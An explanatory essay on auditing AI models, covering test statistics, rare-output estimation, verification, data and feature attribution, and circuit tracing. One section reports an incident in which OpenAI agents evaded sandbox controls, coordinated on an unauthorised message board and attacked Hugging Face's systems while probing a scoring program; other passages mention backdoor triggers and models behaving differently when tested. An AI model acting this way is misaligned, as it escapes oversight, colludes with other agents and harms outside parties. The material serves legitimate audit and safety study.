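Auditors cannot test a model on every possible context, so they test a sample and infer how the model will behave in the rest. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^20 = 10^100 different prompts of twenty tokens. A billion computers that each checked a billion prompts a second for the age of the universe would check fewer than 10^36 of them. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that nobody would type, but real contexts are far longer than twenty tokens and may include whole documents and web search results.

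The arithmetic is the same as for random samples of training data. If a model fails in 0.1 per cent of its uses, the chance that 3,000 independent tests all pass is

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A rate just under that limit would still mean about 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses, the auditor would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

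The calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use. If the auditor tested a medical assistant with questions written by doctors and the public then used it, the 0.1 per cent limit would no longer hold. Attackers are a worse problem, because they look for prompts that make the model fail. The tests must also be independent. The auditor may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of thirty questions than from thirty tests.

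Small failure rates add up when a model works as an agent, which means that it carries out a task in many steps, with tools, and without a person approving each one. With a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

To keep the risk for the whole task at 1 per cent, the error rate per step would have to be about one in 100,000, and showing that would take about 300,000 single-step tests without an error. In practice, each step adds to the context of the next, so the steps are not independent. An agent may notice its error and correct it, or build on it for hours.

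### Forecasting from the worst results

A test that produces no failures can still help predict them, because some prompts come closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that the model misbehaves on each test prompt, even when that probability is tiny. It then uses these measurements to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

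Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each probability into a score,

score = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt was in the test. The points tend to lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of prompts. In an invented example, suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has −ln p = 10 and the riskiest in a thousand has −ln p = 5. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves −ln p again:

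| Number of prompts | −ln p of the riskiest | Chance of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

In this example, a developer who tested only 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failure, but testing 100,000 would likely have turned up a prompt that fails more than a quarter of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models using requests for dangerous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by factors of thousands, though mostly for very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted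 a curve to all the test results did so in 72 per cent.

These figures mostly concern the chance that a model produces one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for telltale keywords. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

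Because the line depends on only ten prompts, a different test set can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when people start using the model differently, and they never forecast further than a thousandfold increase in queries. A service that handles a billion queries handles a million times as many as a test of 1,000, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

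Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their reworded requests and found them accurate on requests outside the test set. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so they had already measured other versions of nearly every "unseen" request. Forecasting for such requests is easier than forecasting for requests on untested subjects.

### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a model will produce a particular token when only between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion leads to it. The model uses greedy decoding, so only the input is random.

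The experiments used very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish word fragments. About 4.3 billion inputs of each kind were run through each model to find the true rates of the tokens being studied. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

One type of method searches for inputs that trigger the token. It uses gradients to find changes to the input that would raise the token's score, samples inputs with more of these changes, and corrects for the resulting bias with the same kind of weights that Angell and colleagues use. The other type records the model's last activation for each of the 65,536 inputs, without searching for a trigger, and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives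 65,536 × 65,536, or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations, and the method counts how many would produce the token.

Searching gave better estimates, but it works only if the search succeeds, and an attacker who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that is hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but anyone can estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. This is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't need a search.

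Two years later, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found serious problems with both types of method. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. The recombining method tends to overestimate, because two uncorrelated parts of an activation can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which an auditor would not know.

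The researchers' own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a chance of one in a million is the product of six chances of one in ten. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those with the highest scores for the token, generates variations of them, and repeats until some of them produce the token. It was less biased than the recombining method, and usually more accurate when the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombining method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

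None of these methods is close to being usable on a real system. The largest model tested has four layers, compared with 36 in Instella, and the behaviour studied is the output of a single token, which a developer could block. But if the methods ever work at full scale, an auditor could use a model's weights to do things that would be impossible with any number of queries.

### Predicting success question by question

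Most users worry more about whether the model will get their task right than about catastrophes. An average test score is a poor guide to that. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this score gives the same estimate of success for an easy problem as for a very hard one.

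They rate each question on 18 scales instead. Most measure how much a question demands of an ability, such as logical reasoning or social understanding, or of a field of knowledge, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A language model rates the questions by written rules, and the team checked that its ratings agreed well with people's. They used it to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, gave the questions to 15 models, and estimated each model's level on every scale.

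In the paper's example with four scales, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only 2. Comparing the two scale by scale gives a reason for the predicted failure, which an average score does not.

One of the scales, volume, covers questions that are hard only because they contain many easy parts. If a model gets each of ten sums right 95 per cent of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time, although ten sums require no more mathematical skill than one.

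A simple program that learned from these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than programs that learned from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks. The program needs only the model's answers, so published weights add nothing here except cheap access to the model. It also predicts only whether a model can do something. A model with a backdoor may be able to answer a question correctly but give a wrong answer because the trigger is present, and no rating of the question's difficulty would reveal that.

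### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification can prove that a network's outputs have a given property for every input in a set, including inputs that nobody tests. A program takes the network's weights, the set of inputs and the property. If it finishes, it has either proved that the property holds for the whole set or found an input that breaks it.

This is easy for the hospital's readmission model. Suppose the hospital wants to be sure that no patient who lives with family and has had at most four admissions gets a score above 30 per cent. Each admission raises the score, so the hospital only has to check a patient with four admissions. For that patient, z = −3 + 2 = −1, and p is 27 per cent.

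Neural networks are harder because they contain switches. A common one, called ReLU, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. Consider a network that computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1. Each term can reach 1, so a quick calculation gives an upper limit of 2 for y. But the two terms are never positive at the same time, and y never exceeds 1. To prove that y stays below 1.5, the program has to treat positive and negative x as separate cases. Every additional switch can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 switches could have 2^300 of them, or about 10^90.

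Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem of verifying a network's properties is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Their program ruled out enough cases early to verify properties of 300-switch networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but they typically prove only that small changes to one picture will not alter the answer.

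Proofs are harder for language models. For every token, Instella computes nearly 250,000 values in the widest parts of its layers (36 layers × 6,912 values), and its attention operation multiplies values by one another, which makes tight limits harder to calculate. The auditor would also need a mathematical definition of the property, but there is no formula for "never gives dangerous advice". Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model's classification of the advice as the definition. A proof would then have to cover both models, and would establish only that the second classifies the first's advice as safe. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the model rounds its results.

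### Getting the same reply twice

Because of that rounding, greedy decoding does not always give the same reply to the same prompt. Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. When the engineers used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The problem affects servers that use graphics chips and those that use other kinds of processors, according to the company's article, quoted in Willison (2025).

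Two auditors who use the same batch size can still get different outputs if their machines differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* compares greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results varied substantially across these combinations with BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and varied less with FP16, which keeps slightly more. They were almost perfectly reproducible with FP32, which keeps about seven digits but uses twice as much memory per number.

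*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that changing only the number format used to run a model can change its reply. The paper offers a correction that makes replies in different formats agree more often but does not guarantee that they will be identical. The correction slows the model by less than 4 per cent when it handles up to four requests at a time.

An auditor who reports a specific failure needs this kind of repeatability, since the developer may otherwise run the same prompt and see nothing wrong. Engineers can provide it, but the model then runs more slowly or uses more memory.

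### Instructions, tools and further training

The company that deploys a model usually adds a system prompt that auditors of the weights have not seen. A few words can change the model's behavior a great deal, as with the fine-tuned model that mentioned wolves under one name but not another.

Jones and colleagues examined this more systematically. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether to accept being shut down. They used a sample of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of the undesirable answer that any prompt in a larger set would produce. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had raised that probability above 50%. Multiple-choice answers may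 also be a poor guide to what the model would do if it could act.

Tools make the context harder to anticipate because they add text that nobody chose in advance, such as a web page or a program's error message. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, as AuditBench did, so an audit of the original weights may not apply to a modified copy. Models may also act differently when the input suggests a test, which would make good behaviour in tests weak evidence about ordinary use.

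### What OpenAI did not foresee

A developer has everything it could publish about its model and can run the model as often as it can afford. If the developer still can't predict what the model will do, outsiders who receive the same material seem unlikely to succeed. On this argument, publication can at best let outsiders predict the model's behavior as well as its developer does.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had the weights, the training data, the code and the records of earlier runs, but in its technical report of August 2026 it calls the agents' actions unintended and says that they began communicating with one another unexpectedly.

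METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Because hundreds of agents did the same thing, the behaviour was common under the unusual conditions they were in, and the outcome had little to do with unlucky draws from a next-token distribution.

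OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were also not independent trials, because once one found a way around a control, the others could read about it. A failure rate from tests of single agents would therefore have been a poor guide to what a thousand would do together.

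The setup in which the model ran also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. An auditor who tested only the product would have underestimated how often a model with the same weights made such attacks in the research environment.

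Still, the incident may have been predictable. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. When OpenAI later reviewed millions of records of its models' work, it found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model. Someone with these records could have predicted that agents given an impossible task would try to get around the controls, though probably not which company they would attack. Patterns are much easier to find in hindsight, but the failure to predict the incident reflects what OpenAI had examined as well as the limits of what anyone could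 have known.

One could still reply that many outside auditors may look where one developer did not, and the two reports on the incident give that reply some support. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR, working from OpenAI's records, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The difference matters for prediction, because a developer who believed OpenAI's account might hide the solutions better but leave agents with just as much reason to attack the scoring.

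The outside investigation also had limits that would apply to many others. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They also started only after the events had happened. One of them, writing in Planned Obsolescence, lists what surprised her about the case, so outside experts had not expected all of it either.

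Even if the weights had been published, outsiders would have had little chance of predicting the behavior from them alone. They would have had to think of running many agents at once, on tasks that happened to be impossible, with a shared server for exchanging messages. The records of training and testing contained more direct evidence. Most open-weight releases leave these records out, although the Olmo 3 release includes logs from its reinforcement learning. With such records, having more auditors would make it more likely that someone notices a trend like the one OpenAI found later, provided that they do not all run the same standard tests.

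## Explaining why a model gave a particular output

People often want an explanation after a model has done something, such as refuse a loan or invent a fact about someone. Widder and colleagues deny that weights, code and documentation can show why a particular outcome occurred. Someone who asks why may want to know which training examples led the model to the output, or which steps inside the model turned the prompt into that output. An auditor needs the training data to answer the first question and the weights to answer the second.

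Chance is a small and well-defined part of either answer. In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, the computer added the second token, which had a probability of 24.5 per cent, because it drew the number 0.70. Anyone with the random seed can confirm the draw, which needs no further explanation. The harder part is explaining why the token's probability, which does not depend on the draw, was 24.5 per cent and not 2 per cent.

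### Matching a reply against the training data

The simplest way to look for a reply's origins is to search the training data for its words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, using an extended version of the infini-gram index. For the largest model, Olmo 2 32B, the tool searches all the training data, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

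1. The program finds the stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data, and extends each one as far as it will go within a sentence.
2. For each stretch it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training data. It keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each remaining stretch.
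4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how closely their wording resembles the prompt and the reply.

The second step favours long or unusual phrases, whose token frequencies multiply to a smaller number. Five common tokens that each make up 1 per cent of the corpus give a product of 10^−10. Three rare tokens that each make up one in 100,000 give 10^−15, so the program ranks the shorter phrase higher. Matching takes about 4.5 seconds for a reply of typical length.

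In one of the team's examples, an OLMo model said that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found documents with the same wording, and the user could open the original web page to judge its reliability. In another, the model solved a problem from the AIME competition, and the line where it calculated the number of ways to choose four things from ten (210) appeared word for word in the later training data.

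However, OLMoTrace does not use the model's weights. It would have returned the same documents if a person had typed the sentence about the Space Needle. Liu and colleagues therefore warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the reply or as evidence that it is true. They assume that training text that overlaps with a reply probably influenced it. This assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual sentence but weak for a well-known fact, which the model may have learned from thousands of pages that were worded differently.

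Exact matching also fails when a model copies something and changes the names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compares OLMoTrace with a method called HST on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages of more than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that also occur in many other documents.

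### Estimating the effect of removing an example

A document helped to cause an output if the model would have produced something different without it. To test this directly, a developer would have to train the model again with the document left out, and Olmo 2 has 3.2 billion documents to try. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without any retraining:

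change in φ ≈ (1/n) × ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ̂)

- z is the training example to remove, and n is the number of training examples.
- θ̂ stands for the trained weights.
- φ is the behaviour to explain, expressed as a number that depends on the weights, such as the logarithm of the probability of a reply.
- L(z, θ̂) is the model's loss on the example.
- ∇ means the gradient, a list of how much a quantity would change for a small increase in each weight.
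- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. It describes how steeply the average loss over all the training examples rises as the weights move away from θ̂. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ means that the two lists on either side of H⁻¹ combine into a single number.

The formula is easier to follow from right to left. The gradient of L measures how strongly the example pulls on each weight. H⁻¹ converts the removal of that pull into a movement of the weights, which is small if the other examples hold them firmly in place. The gradient of φ converts that movement into a change in behaviour.

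The mean of 1, 2 and 9 is a model with one weight. The value θ̂ = 4 minimises the average of the losses ½(x − θ)². For the number 9, the slope of the loss at 4 is 4 − 9 = −5. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so H is 1. The behaviour to explain is the mean itself, so its gradient is also 1. The formula gives

(1/3) × 1 × 1 × (−5) = −1.67

It predicts that removing the 9 will lower the mean from 4 to 2.33. The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

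The prediction is wrong because the formula follows a straight line, while the mean follows a curve as the weight of the 9 decreases. When the 9 counts half as much as the other numbers, the mean is (1 + 2 + 4.5) / 2.5 = 3, and the formula's prediction of 3.17 is still close. The error shrinks as the number of examples grows, with the formula predicting two thirds of the true change for three numbers and 99.9 per cent for a thousand.

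Language models have plenty of training examples, but applying the formula to them raises other problems. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the average loss can't fall any further, but developers usually stop before that. It also ignores the order in which the model saw the examples. The calculation is also enormous. For Instella's 3 billion weights, H would have 9 × 10^18 entries. For a model with 32 billion weights and 3.2 billion training documents, the gradients of all the documents would contain about 10^20 numbers. Liu and colleagues call influence functions effective on a small scale but intractable for trillions of tokens.

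Researchers therefore use shortcuts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the main ones: replacing H with a simpler approximation, compressing the gradients into much shorter lists, and following the weights through training. An outsider can follow the weights only if the developer has published checkpoints. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) proposes a version of influence functions that does not use H.

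### Checking the estimates by retraining

Since the shortcuts could be wrong, researchers check them against models they have actually retrained. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains step by step. The researcher picks many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records its output for a given query. The researcher then predicts each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

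The mean of 1, 2 and 9 is small enough to check completely:

| Numbers kept | Predicted mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 9 | 4.67 | 5 |
| 2 and 9 | 5 | 5.5 |

Both columns have the same order, so the score is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is wrong. An auditor using a method with a high score may therefore learn which data mattered more, but not how much any of it mattered.

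Even this check takes a lot of computing. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies it to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a small set of text, using 100 training runs, each on a random half of the data. Doing the same for the first stage of Olmo 3's training would take as much computing as running that stage 50 times. The paper also removes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model, and compares the damage with that caused by removing the same number of examples at random.

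Randomness in training makes the check harder. Removing one document among billions probably changes an output less than changing the random seed would, so a single retraining without it could neither confirm nor refute the document's score. Researchers can average over many seeds or remove many documents at once. Both require more computation, and the second doesn't test any individual document's score.

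The results for language models are discouraging so far. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites three studies from 2022 to 2026 in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. It also discusses an attack in which Rosser and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to choose and alter training examples to change a model's behaviour. The attack worked reliably only on image models, and its effect on language models faded with longer training.

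Some tests of attribution methods avoid retraining by checking something easier. In one used in *TRAK* (2023), researchers fine-tune a model on a collection of abstracts and identify facts it can state only after fine-tuning. An attribution method passes if it gives high scores to abstracts that state the same fact. But an abstract that states a fact isn't necessarily the one that taught it to the model.

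The opposite mistake is also possible. A document may get a high score because it shares some other property with the query, such as its language or format. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not verify that the high-scoring documents had the property being studied, and describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of whether they do.

Repeated content is a problem for methods that remove one training example at a time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that redundant documents lower the performance of attribution methods. If a thousand pages claim that a certain politician took a bribe, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each should get a score near zero, even though the model would not make the claim if all thousand were missing. The scores can therefore be accurate without showing where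 the claim came from. An auditor would do better to search for the claim, remove every page that makes it, and retrain the model if they can afford to.

### Scoring the parts of an input

An auditor with the weights can study how the model got from one input to one output without using the training data. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. In this field, a "feature" is an input, such as a patient's age, not one of the internal patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds.

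Anyone can read the hospital readmission model's scores off its weights, as with the two patients compared earlier. Neural networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways, and researchers have proposed several methods for dividing the output among the inputs. SHAP averages the effect of adding an input over all the orders in which inputs can be added. Integrated gradients adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one.

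Both methods are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the actual and baseline outputs. They are also linear, meaning if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for some questions about a model, the scores from any complete and linear method are no better than a random guess.

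An invented example with one input shows why. Two lenders score an applicant who earns 40,000 a year, and both use an income of 20,000 as the baseline. The first lender's model adds 1 point for every thousand. The second adds 2 points for every thousand up to 35,000, then subtracts 2 for every thousand above that.

| | Gain from 20,000 to 40,000 | Score for income | Effect of earning another 1,000 |
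|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 | 1 point more |
| Second lender | 15 × 2 − 5 × 2 = 20 | 20 | 2 points less |

Because the method is complete, it must give income a score of 20 for both models. An applicant cannot tell from that score whether a pay rise would help.

The theorem generalises this example. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any score and any pattern of behaviour near the applicant's data, it contains a model that behaves that way and still gives that score. Neural networks are flexible enough for this to be a real concern.

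The result applies to someone who sees only the scores. An applicant who could query the model would enter an income of 41,000 and look at the answer. Both lenders' models give the same applicant the same result every time, so chance is not involved. The method loses the information when it reduces a curve to one number.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem also affects very simple models. In a film review containing the words "not good", neither word makes the review negative by itself, so any split of the score between them is arbitrary. The paper proves a different impossibility result for inputs that interact like this, and proposes scoring the group instead. That helps when someone can identify the right groups, but it doesn't answer the applicant's question about a pay rise, which involves only one input.

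### Following the steps with attribution graphs

Feature attribution does not show the steps between a model's input and its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a method for tracing some of these steps. The method produces an "attribution graph" for one output token after one prompt.

1. The researchers train a substitute for part of the model. In every layer, a language model has a block of artificial neurons that usually respond to many unrelated things. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to produce the same results as these blocks with features that, like those of a sparse autoencoder, are active only rarely and often make sense to people.
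2. They run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. They keep these patterns fixed. They also measure the substitute's errors and add them back as "error nodes", so that the final output exactly matches the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is a simple multiplication:

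   contribution = a × w

   where a is the activation of the earlier feature and w is the strength of its connection to the later one. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions.
4. They remove the features and connections with little effect on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
5. They group similar features by hand, label the groups, and test the resulting account by changing the features in the original model.

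In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. It might have memorised a similar sentence or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

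To test the path, the team suppressed the "Dallas" features. The "Texas" features weakened, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. These experiments are much better evidence than the graph because they change the original model rather than the substitute. They show that the model used an intermediate step that nobody could see in its answer.

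The team chose examples that had worked. They roughly estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. One reason is that the substitute does not closely match the original model. Without its error nodes, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The error nodes make the outputs match but have no interpretation. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

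The method also takes a lot of work. Someone has to train a substitute for each model before drawing any graphs. After the fourth step, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and a person has to label the features, group them and decide what to test. Each graph explains only one token. The replies Liu and colleagues used to time OLMoTrace averaged 458 tokens, so fully explaining a reply of that length would take hundreds of graphs.

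Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can use the method on open-weight models. Anthropic later released a library for this, *circuit-tracer*. According to its PyPI page, it calculates a graph, displays it, and lets users change the features to see whether the output changes as expected. It works only on models for which someone has already trained transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, have since used such graphs to replicate and extend the original work. One of the clearer benefits of open weights is that outsiders can check an explanation by intervening in the model instead of trusting the company's diagram.

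### Several explanations for one network

A graph can pass its tests without being the only account that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks so small that they could enumerate the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as

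(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. If researchers could identify a network's mechanism from its weights, they should be able to tell which formula the network uses.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of a network that give the right answers on their own. They found 85, each with an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They then started with two candidate formulas and searched for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed the neurons' values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Such interventions are the standard test for this kind of explanation,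 but here they could not distinguish between the two formulas.

When the team increased the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of these networks had exactly one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. The experiments also involve toy networks, and the problem may be less severe in networks that perform more tasks. When the team trained one network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four. Language models perform far more tasks,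 but nobody has shown that this leaves only one explanation.

The pragmatic reply is persuasive for most audits, but two explanations of a language model might agree on every prompt an auditor has tried and differ on the next one, which is less of a risk with XOR because it has only four possible inputs. The auditor should therefore look for a prompt on which the explanations predict different outputs, and run it. Competing explanations may also both be partly right, like the two-step path and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. But 85 candidate circuits are a problem for someone who plans to repair a model by changing its weights, because they need to know which parts it really uses.

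### Networks with a few hundred weights

Partial explanations of large models do not show whether anyone could explain a trained network completely. To test this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also worked on Wu and Hilton's rare-output methods, published *AlgZoo* (2026), a set of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks. In the task ARC has studied most, a network is given a list of numbers and must output the position of the second-largest.

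The smallest network that ARC describes for this task has ten weights and reads two numbers. ARC also built a perfect version of it by hand, whose two neurons are easy to follow.

1. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.
2. After the second, they hold ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0.
3. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2. The score for the second position is the reverse, −2.

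The network picks the first position, which is correct because 3 is the second-largest of the two. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but it weights the two numbers slightly unequally, by about one part in 2,000, so it makes a mistake when they are almost equal, roughly once in 13,000 attempts.

ARC calculated that error rate from the weights, without running the network on any examples, and uses "explanation" to mean this kind of calculation. A good explanation should let someone estimate how often a network is right at least as accurately as random tests would with the same amount of computing. ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding, which counts the facts in an explanation that have to be read from the weights because they cannot be derived. This standard rules out an "explanation" that just lists what a network does in every case. The ten-weight network needs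 about 40 such yes-or-no facts, which is plausibly no more than had to be determined in training.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Nearly 100% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

ARC has worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons in the 432-weight network do. One of them holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the others have many strong connections, and small errors in the description of each neuron add up. Anyone can measure the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points by running it on 10,000 random lists. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random testing with a calculation from the weights.

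This is a much higher standard than most auditors need. Someone who wants to know why a model answered "Austin" does not have to explain its accuracy on every possible question. AlgZoo still helps separate the possible causes of the difficulty, because its networks use no random draws, anyone can download them, and all their weights would fit on a few printed pages. ARC also built its own network for lists of ten numbers, which is right 99 per cent of the time. Its workings are understood because people designed them, unlike those of the obscure version that training produced.

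### What European law requires of an explanation

Publishing a formula does not satisfy European data protection law when a person is entitled to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found that she was a poor credit risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

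An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought that the woman should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives a person affected by an automated decision a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because people need a short explanation that they can understand. The company can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the authority or court,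 which decides what the person may see.

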